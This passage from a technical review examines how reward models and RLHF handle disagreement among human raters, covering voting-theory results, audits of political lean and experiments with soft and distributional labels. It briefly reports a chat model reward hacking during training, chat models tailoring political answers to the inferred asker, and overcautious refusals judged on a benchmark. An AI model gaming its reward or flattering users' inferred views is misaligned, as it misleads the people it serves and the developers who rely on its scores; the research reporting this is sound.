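| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Votes won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.25 |

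(The paper also counts a tie between each answer and itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

A has the highest average value and beats both B and C, yet B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, 0.15 above A's, because it beats C so heavily. With β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give A or B before training would then give B about four times as often as A. If raters had never seen C, the model would give A about 58 times as often as B.

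B is still a defensible choice, since A is worth nothing to 40% of raters. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring answers that are broadly acceptable over ones that people love or hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. But few developers have deliberately chosen Borda. Those who take a majority vote on each comparison before training get the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. With enough raters per comparison, Copeland would pick A.

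The Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely. If slightly more than a tenth of the raters, all supporters of A, pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 0.60 and A would win.

No formula can recover an answer's average value to raters from their votes. Suppose half of raters gain 3 points from an answer, compared with a neutral alternative, and half lose 1. The votes split evenly, and raters gain 1 point on average. If half gain 1 point and half lose 3, the votes still split evenly, but raters lose 1 point on average.

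*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit. Methods that minimize an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward model training does, can't consistently estimate how much raters' score gaps vary without information about the raters. The limit should also apply to the remedy Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, a distributional reward model that predicts a spread of scores, no matter how accurately it predicts votes.

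### When a score contradicts every rater

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can score each answer freely. Actual reward models use the same parameters for every answer, so raising one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They ask whether it satisfies two standard requirements from the theory of voting:

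- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some achievable set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair, training should produce that ranking.

Training with the Bradley-Terry formula, or with any other loss function from a broad family, can violate both, even when every rater gives a complete and consistent ranking.

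A simplified version of their proof shows how. Suppose the only features are length and warmth. Seventy percent of raters like length and like warmth three times as much, while the other 30% dislike length and don't care about warmth. They compare three answers:

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium and warm | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Long and warm | 2 | 1 | 1.15 |

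The larger camp prefers the longer answer in every pair and the smaller camp prefers the shorter one, so every vote splits 70/30. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and the reward model can match them by adding 0.58 points per unit of length and no points for warmth.

A variant of the short answer could be slightly shorter, and warmer by half that amount. Both camps prefer the variant, the larger for its warmth and the smaller for its brevity, but the reward model scores the original higher because it is longer. Adding comparisons that involve the variant to the training data changes the weights, but the model still scores the original higher.

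Training on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency in this setting. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that meets both requirements. It ranks answers by the head-to-head contests they win, as far as a weighted sum allows, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another way to meet both, using linear programming.

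The theorem proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. In the example, the two answers in the reversed pair are almost identical, so it matters little which one wins. Reward models also usually learn their features instead of using fixed ones, although Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

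Meeting these requirements wouldn't protect a minority either. Pareto optimality doesn't constrain the scores on the pet question because raters aren't unanimous, and pairwise majority consistency requires the refusal to get the higher score.

### How much average value can be lost

Another way to judge a training method is by how satisfied it leaves users on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of the average satisfaction they might have had.

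They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each rater, and that each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry formula. Votes then carry some information about how strongly raters prefer an answer, because raters choose more consistently when they care more. How consistently they choose also depends on a parameter, s. With s = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the rater picks the higher-valued answer 62% of the time.

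Votes carry limited information about how strongly raters care, because a rater who cares ten times as much can't vote ten times as consistently. Suppose that 20% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With s = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50/50. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the votes don't reveal which answer is special.

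Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to show that, with one comparison per rater and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 5 the limit is 2.5. Their other results concern particular methods:

| Method | No penalty for leaving the starting model | With the penalty or an equivalent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about s when s is large, and at most on the order of s² (6.4 at s = 5) | Can grow exponentially with s |
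| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2, the best possible guarantee | About s/2 |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of the other answers then depend mainly on how they fare against that one, so they are a poor guide to how those answers compare with each other. The example in the proof relies on a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

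Nash learning avoids the problem by not using scores. It looks for a chat model whose answers would win, on average, at least half the votes against those of any other permitted model. This protects average value, but not necessarily a minority's preferences. If raters split 70/30 between two answers and there is no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer.

All of these figures describe the worst case, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how much value RLHF usually loses. Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

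### When the majority's answer is the right target

A defender of the usual pipeline can argue that a reward model should learn the majority's choice when dissent is error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this. Pooled training ranks answers by average value if raters' values for each answer vary independently around its average, and the variation has the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Tired raters may meet these conditions, and so may raters with many small, unrelated quirks. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions vary much more about mentioning the grant than about leaving it out.

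Another reply is that a chat model has to give some answer, so it will always disappoint someone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences is a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers think of it that way. Showing that the standard method favors majorities is therefore not enough to reject it, because the alternative may be worse.

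Giving answers in proportion to the votes would satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If users split 70/30 like the raters and all care equally, a chat model that always refuses gives 70% of them the answer they prefer. If it refuses 70% of the time and lists methods 30% of the time, that falls to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). To do better than 70%, the model needs to know something about the user or ask what "physically discipline" means.

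It also matters whether the same people are always in the minority. If a different 30% is in the minority on each question, everyone gets the answer they prefer about 70% of the time. If the minority is always the same camp, its members never get their preferred answer on the questions that divide the camps. An audit that counts only the share of votes the chat model's answers would win gives 70% in both cases, so a developer needs to track individual raters to notice that one group always loses.

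## What trained reward models do with contested comparisons

The calculations so far describe a reward model that fits the raters' votes perfectly. A real one has to score answers that no rater has compared, so it can only learn from other comparisons which answers are likely to divide people. In principle, if raters tend to split over refusals like the one about pets, the model should give the two answers similar scores, and a developer could treat the small gap as a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score divisive answers this way.

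### Score gaps on new comparisons

The researchers trained reward models separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and held out 500 comparisons from each dataset for testing. Some models trained on only the majority's label. Others trained on every rater's label, so a three-to-one vote supplied three examples for one answer and one for the other. Most used the Bradley-Terry formula, but for HelpSteer2 the researchers also trained regression models, which directly predict an answer's rating from 1 to 5. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork's with 27 billion parameters and NVIDIA's Nemotron with 70 billion. Both had trained on HelpSteer2 data, so the researchers tested them only on MultiPref.

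The analysis grouped the test comparisons by how the raters had voted. In an agreed preference, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most raters called the answers equal. The rest of the analysis concerned contested comparisons, including a strongly contested subset in which raters on both sides had strong preferences.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models produce similar score gaps for contested comparisons and agreed preferences, whichever labels they were trained on. In the regression model trained on majority labels, the average gap was 1.57 points for agreed preferences, 1.22 for contested comparisons and 0.86 for agreed ties. "Similar" slightly overstates this result, since 1.22 is about halfway between the other two figures. But the average gap was larger, at 1.34, for comparisons where raters disagreed strongly.

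Averages aren't enough for a developer who wants to find contested comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test whether a small gap could identify the strongly contested ones. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested comparison has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen comparison from the rest. All of their single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance (0.50).

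The scores below 0.5 may be due to chance. About 11% of MultiPref comparisons are strongly contested, so a test set of 500 should contain roughly 55, which gives a margin of error of at least 0.08 either way. Still, none of these signals scored well above 0.5, as a useful warning signal would have.

### Why keeping every label doesn't fix this

Training on every label did shrink the gaps, but it shrank them for agreed comparisons too. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models assigned to whichever answer they scored higher:

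| Dataset | Labels used | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref | All | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2 | All | 72% | 63% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on every label became less confident about all comparisons. Even where no rater had voted against the majority, it gave the better answer only a 67% chance of winning, on average. The regression model's average gap for agreed preferences fell even further, from 1.57 points to 0.68.

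A single score can't represent both how good an answer is and how much people disagree about it. Suppose four raters give a blunt answer scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, and all give a bland answer a 3. Regression training favors the average, so a model that learns from all eight ratings will score both answers 3. That puts both 1 point above a weak answer that everyone rates 2. The scores don't show that, in the original ratings, all four raters prefer the bland answer to the weak one, while two prefer the blunt answer to the weak one by a wide margin and two prefer the weak one.

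The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a split vote as a small gap between two answers' rewards, but it represents general indifference the same way. In all of these models, pairs that raters agreed were tied had smaller gaps than pairs where raters agreed on a preference, so a developer who looks for small gaps will tend to find pairs of equally good answers.

The model also has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree. If longer answers win 65% of votes, a reward model that relies on length will score the longer answer about 0.6 points higher in every pair, including those where half the raters find it tedious. To do better, it would have to learn on which questions raters disagree about length, and a few votes per comparison provide little evidence of that.

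Smaller gaps don't necessarily make a chat model more balanced, either, because training can amplify them. In the previous section's example with β = 0.1, a 67% probability would become odds of about 1,200 to 1. Zhang and colleagues instead propose distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores.

### Language models as judges

It is uncertain how well the language models that now stand in for many raters reproduce human judgments when people disagree, as Radharapu, Revel and colleagues note in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025). These judges compare two answers or grade them one at a time, and their verdicts can serve as training labels or benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the standard prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie:

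| Type of comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often for contested comparisons as for agreed ones, although it could declare ties and did so for most pairs that raters considered equal. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for contested comparisons than for agreed ones, but not when the comparisons were strongly contested.

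Zhang and colleagues infer that judges promote the majority's preference. These figures don't establish that, because they measure how often the judge picked a winner, not whether the majority picked the same one.

The judge did consistently favor some kinds of answers, though. Among contested MultiPref comparisons based on potentially harmful requests, an answer that complied beat a refusal 68% of the time and lost 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that didn't. A plain statement that the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time, while refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65% of the time.

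In another test, the researchers used questions too vague to answer directly. A judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings, but 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. Either approach can be sensible for the pet question, so a developer who chose to have the model ask would lose points for a reasonable policy.

WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, shows how this can affect published results. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters, then read them. In 21 cases, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the answer that complied in all 21. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one of the chat models asked for clarification, and its answer lost in five of the six.

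The numbers are small, and the 50 prompts came from a model's predictions instead of actual votes. Some of the refusals may have been overcautious by almost anyone's standards. But if a developer decides its chat model should refuse whenever a substantial minority would want it to, this benchmark will count that decision as a lack of ability.

### A political lean without any voters

A reward model that scores one answer above another on a contested question will favor some people's opinions over others'. Several audits have tried to find out whose. Any lean they find could come from the raters, the language model the developer started with, or the wording of the test.

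Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three public reward models, all trained on standard preference datasets, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap varied a lot by topic. Left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher on climate change, while right-leaning ones scored about 0.1 points higher on taxes.

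The researchers also found this pattern in reward models they trained on facts, so it may not come only from left-leaning raters outvoting everyone else. They used four datasets of true and false statements or answers, such as science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found. They trained a reward model on each dataset from each of three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 scored left-leaning statements higher.

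The labels in these datasets marked answers as true or false, so there were no preference votes to discard. A left lean can therefore appear even when no conservative rater was outvoted. Fulay and colleagues also trained a simple model on short sequences of words to test whether superficial wording caused the lean. The model reproduced the lean for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets. They did not determine where the lean comes from.

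Raters may still have contributed to the lean in the public models, since the same result can have several causes. The two experiments can't show how much each cause contributes, because the models differ in their training data, starting points and score scales.

### What the base model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, isolated the influence of the starting, or base, model. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how highly the models ranked words about individual achievement (which psychologists call "agency") and words about relationships ("communion").

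Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words, such as "Freedom", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words, such as "Love", higher. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

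The researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The difference between the two models was largest early in training and then narrowed, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. Since both models learned from the same votes, the difference can't have come from the raters. The base models already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words before any preference training.

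Training on about 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset was enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Two other reward models showed a large difference even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves part of the base model. MultiPref and *HelpSteer3-Preference* each have well under 100,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on either could easily inherit some of its values from its base model.

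Christian and colleagues present pretraining as the answer to the question that Fulay and colleagues left open, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" isn't a position on labor unions, and comparing two base models can't reveal a lean that both share. Fulay and colleagues also cite work by Santurkar and others (2023) in which base models started further to the right and moved left during fine-tuning. If that holds generally, something in fine-tuning also contributes to the lean.

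### How the test can create a lean

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) measured how closely seven open reward models matched the opinions of 60 demographic groups. She had each model score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with each group's answers. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

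That is hard to reconcile with a left lean, especially since both audits include UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant. But the two studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole distribution of answers matched a group's.

Elle's measure also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes" to a question and 40% answers "no". If a reward model scores "yes" 3 points higher, its scores convert to 95% "yes" and 5% "no", for an alignment of 0.65 out of 1. If another model scores "no" 0.1 points higher, its scores convert to 47.5% "yes" and 52.5% "no", for an alignment of 0.88. The second model gets the higher alignment even though it scores the minority's answer higher.

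A model that scores all answers nearly equally will therefore appear closest to the groups that are most divided internally. This could partly explain why people with low incomes or no major party ranked as well represented and people with more extreme ideologies as poorly represented, with broadly similar rankings for all seven models. A simple check would be to add a dummy model that gives every answer the same score and see which groups it appears to represent.

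Elle also added a demographic description to the prompt, or told the model to answer as a member of a particular group. Neither reliably brought the scores closer to that group's opinions. Chat models are much more sensitive to such cues. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six leading chat models, varying only what the person asking said about themselves. All six leaned left by default. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, all six moved to the right of center, and the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points.

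A left-leaning result on a standard questionnaire may therefore partly reflect a chat model's prediction about who gives such questionnaires. Elle's results suggest that older reward models are less prone to this, but most of her data date from late 2024, and her study ended before the newest models came out.

A newer reward model's scores do depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that when only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt changed, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave identical answers systematically higher scores if the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

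On its own, this bonus has little effect on training. The algorithm usually compares answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to all of them cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers are more concerned that the reward model also gives higher scores to answers tailored to the prompt's demographic details, because this teaches the chat model to treat people differently. The test rules out differences in the answers as the cause, but the raters or the base model could still be responsible.

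### Has anyone traced a lean to discarded dissent?

None of these audits compares a reward model trained on all the votes with one trained after the minority's votes were removed, and no other study seems to make that comparison and then measure the models' opinions. Elle trained no models, Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the amount of data, and the fact-based models' training data had no dissenting votes to remove.

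*Rejected Dialects* (2025), an audit of how reward models treat African American Language, points out that little is known about who rated the answers in most reward datasets. Without that information, an auditor who finds that a model favors one side of a contested comparison can't tell whether raters who preferred the other side were outvoted or never hired. Keeping every vote would help only if they were outvoted.

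Testing whether majority voting shifts a reward model's political lean would take little work, because Zhang and colleagues already have pairs of reward models that share a base model and a set of comparisons and differ only in whether they learned the majority's labels or everyone's. The missing experiment is to score the political statements from Fulay and colleagues with both models in a pair. MultiPref may be a weak test because most of its disagreements are about style, so it would be better to train the models on comparisons that are known to divide raters politically. The analysis should also adjust for the smaller score gaps that come with training on every label, which would make any lean appear to shrink even if the ranking of the statements stayed the same.

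## Training experiments that keep, average or discard disagreement

Researchers have trained models on the same ratings, varied how they handled disagreement, and measured how toxic the answers were or how well the model predicted people's preferences. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment to test whether discarding minority votes changes a reward model's political leanings.

### Five rules for the same ratings

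*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Some of the prompts were hostile, and some of the answers were offensive because they came from an uncensored chat model. Each participant rated five answers, using a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each one was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings, 5,475 for each quality.

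The researchers removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving the same rating on all five qualities. None of these checks compares a participant with others.

About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers. The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways, and used direct preference optimization to train seven open models on each version. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average fall compared with the same models before training:

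| Rule | Label for an answer rated 1, 4 and 4 | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 1, 4 and 4, as separate examples | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 0.158 |
| One random rating | 1 or 4 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | None (the answer is dropped) | 0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment.

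### Disagreement or more data?

The rules also differ in how much data they leave. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, so the consensus rule kept only about 260 of the 1,761. Keeping every rating gave up to 5,475 examples, about 21 times as many. The consensus rule could therefore have done poorly mostly because it left so little data.

The amount of data can't so easily explain why averaging did better than majority voting, because both rules give each answer one label. Averaging also nearly matched the rule that keeps all ratings, with about a third as many labels. (The paper doesn't report how many training pairs each rule produced, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

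But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement. An answer rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same label as one that everybody rates 3. If averaging works almost as well as a method that keeps disagreement, the benefit probably comes mainly from using everyone's ratings to make the label more precise.

Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage here because ties were common. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie, and three raters on a five-point scale can easily give three different scores. The researchers broke ties at random, so the majority vote was often just one randomly chosen rating. This would explain why the two rules had such similar results. Majority voting should lose less information when four or five raters choose between two answers.

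Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they kept all ratings but reduced the scale to three points, toxicity fell by 0.225, and with only two options it fell by 0.198. Coarser labels worked less well even though no rater was outvoted. However, the two-option version also dropped neutral ratings.

### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

Comparing a filtered dataset with a random sample of the same size separates the effect of agreement from the effect of quantity. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a simpler task, deciding whether social media posts are sexist. Six raters had judged each post. The researchers turned each post into a training pair in which the majority's verdict is preferred to the opposite verdict, and trained GPT-4o on various subsets.

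The 1,661 pairs ranked as most reliable were all unanimous. Training on them gave the same F1 score, 0.821, as training on all 5,536 pairs (F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Random subsets did about as well, so this result is not evidence that filtering by reliability helps. The most reliable half of the data gave 0.819 and a random half gave 0.814, a difference well within chance. Two small open models showed the same pattern.

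With only 554 training pairs, a Llama model scored lower when trained on unanimous examples than on random ones (0.512 against 0.543), and a Qwen model scored no better. Filtering by agreement therefore didn't help even though the test scored models on matching the majority, where one would most expect a benefit.

Some divided votes make poor training labels. When the researchers trained GPT-4o only on posts that had split the raters three to three, its score fell from 0.724 to 0.653. A tied vote has no majority, so whichever verdict the pipeline marks as correct is arbitrary, a problem that recording the tie would have avoided.

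Soft labels do exactly that. A soft label is the share of raters who chose each answer, so a three-to-one vote becomes 75% and a tie becomes 50%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on soft labels and on majority labels for the same comparisons. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

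| Training data | Labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Soft labels were more accurate in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference favored majority labels. Soft labels would plausibly help more on PPE-P than on RewardBench, because PPE-P consists of human preferences while RewardBench has one correct answer per pair.

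The clearer benefit was in how confident the reward models were. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%, while the one trained on soft labels scored 0.236.

Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to train a small chat model. The reward model trained on majority labels quickly led to reward hacking, in which the chat model found ways to score well without giving better answers. They judged this with another reward model, so the result is weak evidence of whose preferences the chat model served.

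Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, cites several settings in which soft labels improved predictions. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, compared majority labels with soft labels and with models of individual raters. It found no clear difference in F1 in any of 16 comparisons.

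### A judge with its own standard

To find out whether a training rule preserves a minority's preferences, researchers have to measure how well the model's answers satisfy that minority. Lower toxicity isn't enough evidence, because a chat model could become less toxic by giving bland, polite answers that suit most raters but not the rest.

Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's judgment for every group. They checked it against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. This suggests its scores are sensible, but it doesn't suggest they represent the participants.

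In another part of their study, they trained models on ratings from different groups, using the same number from each. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives'. But when rating the same answers, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher emotional awareness rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

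These groups seem to have had a different idea of what counts as emotionally aware. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might produce the answers those participants wanted and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. The paper presents the lower scores as differences in emotional awareness, but they could also reflect differences between the group's standard and the judge's. Asking members of each group to rate the models trained on their own feedback would help settle this.

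An AI judge can also favor methods that give less weight to dissenting raters. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters and adjusted their influence on training accordingly. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, this raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains persisted with a different AI judge. The method may well have helped by reducing the influence of careless raters, but it could produce the same gains by giving less weight to careful raters whose tastes the judge doesn't share.

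### Predicting a spread of scores

Soft labels still leave the reward model with one score per answer, which can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. A distributional reward model instead predicts how scores vary across raters. The version that Zhang and colleagues developed works as follows:

1. For each answer, the reward model predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation represents how widely raters' scores spread around the mean.
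2. For a pair of answers, the difference between their scores then follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is centered on the gap between the two means, and it is wider if raters disagree more about either answer.
3. Fixed cutoffs divide this curve into labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference.
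4. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the raters' labels as closely as possible.

Suppose two pairs of answers both have a mean gap of zero. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other:

| Standard deviation | Strongly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
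| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

If most raters are indifferent between the answers in one pair, and raters split evenly over which answer is better in another, a Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs the same 50% preference probability.

The earlier method from Siththaranjan and colleagues also predicts a mean and a spread, but it learns only from which answer the rater preferred. The version by Zhang and colleagues also uses ties and the strength of each preference, and it allows for raters who tend to judge similar answers alike.

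They also tried a simpler approach for HelpSteer2, in which a classifier predicts the share of raters who will give each score from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if the shares of 1s and 5s are both high. Unlike a normal distribution, the predicted shares can have two separate peaks, as when half of raters love an answer and half hate it.

### How well does this find contested comparisons?

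Zhang and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with individual raters' choices, and used AUROC to measure how well it identified strongly contested comparisons:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, wins only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
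| Mean and spread, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models detect disagreement better than the Bradley-Terry models and are about as accurate, except for the classifier, which is a couple of points less accurate. A developer who already has several ratings per comparison could therefore use them with little loss of accuracy.

The paper reports an AUROC improvement of 0.16, but part of that comes from the Bradley-Terry models doing slightly worse than chance. The best results beat chance by 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2.

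About 55 of every 500 MultiPref comparisons are strongly contested. If a developer used a warning score with an AUROC of 0.615 to flag the 55 most suspicious comparisons, about 11 of them would be contested, compared with about six if the developer flagged 55 at random. The estimate of 11 assumes that the scores for contested and other comparisons follow bell curves of equal width. This improvement is useful for deciding which comparisons deserve more raters, but four out of five flags would be false alarms, and the developer would miss 80% of the contested comparisons.

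The small test set leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.08 here too. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 when the researchers treated small gaps as the warning sign, so using large gaps instead would have scored 0.600, nearly as good as the new method. Nobody would have known to do that in advance, and the result may be a fluke, but the new method's advantage on MultiPref needs testing on more data.

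Studies of other tasks have also found it hard to predict disagreement from text. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, models trained on soft labels beat a baseline that only weighs which words appear by just 0.01 to 0.08 in AUROC. In *RA-DPO*, predicted agreement correlated only weakly with actual agreement (0.35).

That weak correlation made predicted agreement much less useful than actual agreement. Wang and colleagues let their main GPT-4o model skip the half of the posts it was most likely to get wrong. It got 87.9% of the remaining posts right when it chose using only its own confidence, 88.7% when it also used predicted agreement, and 96.2% when it used the raters' actual agreement instead of the prediction. Almost all the benefit depended on having actual ratings for each post, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

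Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove divisive comparisons when training a chat model, or handle them specially. They didn't train a chat model this way, so it's unknown whether such weak detection of divisive comparisons would improve one. Removing the comparisons would also discard the dissent again, so whether the dissent is kept depends on how developers handle them.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes an approach similar to the classifier's, predicting a probability for each of several quality ratings. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. The paper argues that the predicted distribution can capture disagreement between raters, but the accuracy gains aren't evidence of this, because a wide spread can also reflect the model's uncertainty about an answer's quality.

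### What anchor labels fix

Wins and losses alone can't determine the absolute size of a spread. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, the mean gap could be 0.52 with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference, or 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged.

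This alone wouldn't keep a developer from finding the most divisive answer, since multiplying every spread by ten doesn't change their order. But Fang and colleagues found that a model trained without further information learned means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so a developer could learn little from the spread beyond what the mean already showed.

To fix this, they add two yes-or-no labels for individual answers: whether the answer clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the low bar is at -1 and the high bar at 1. If 84% of raters think an answer clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, a normal distribution must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. The paper proves that the two shares determine the mean and standard deviation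 for every answer.

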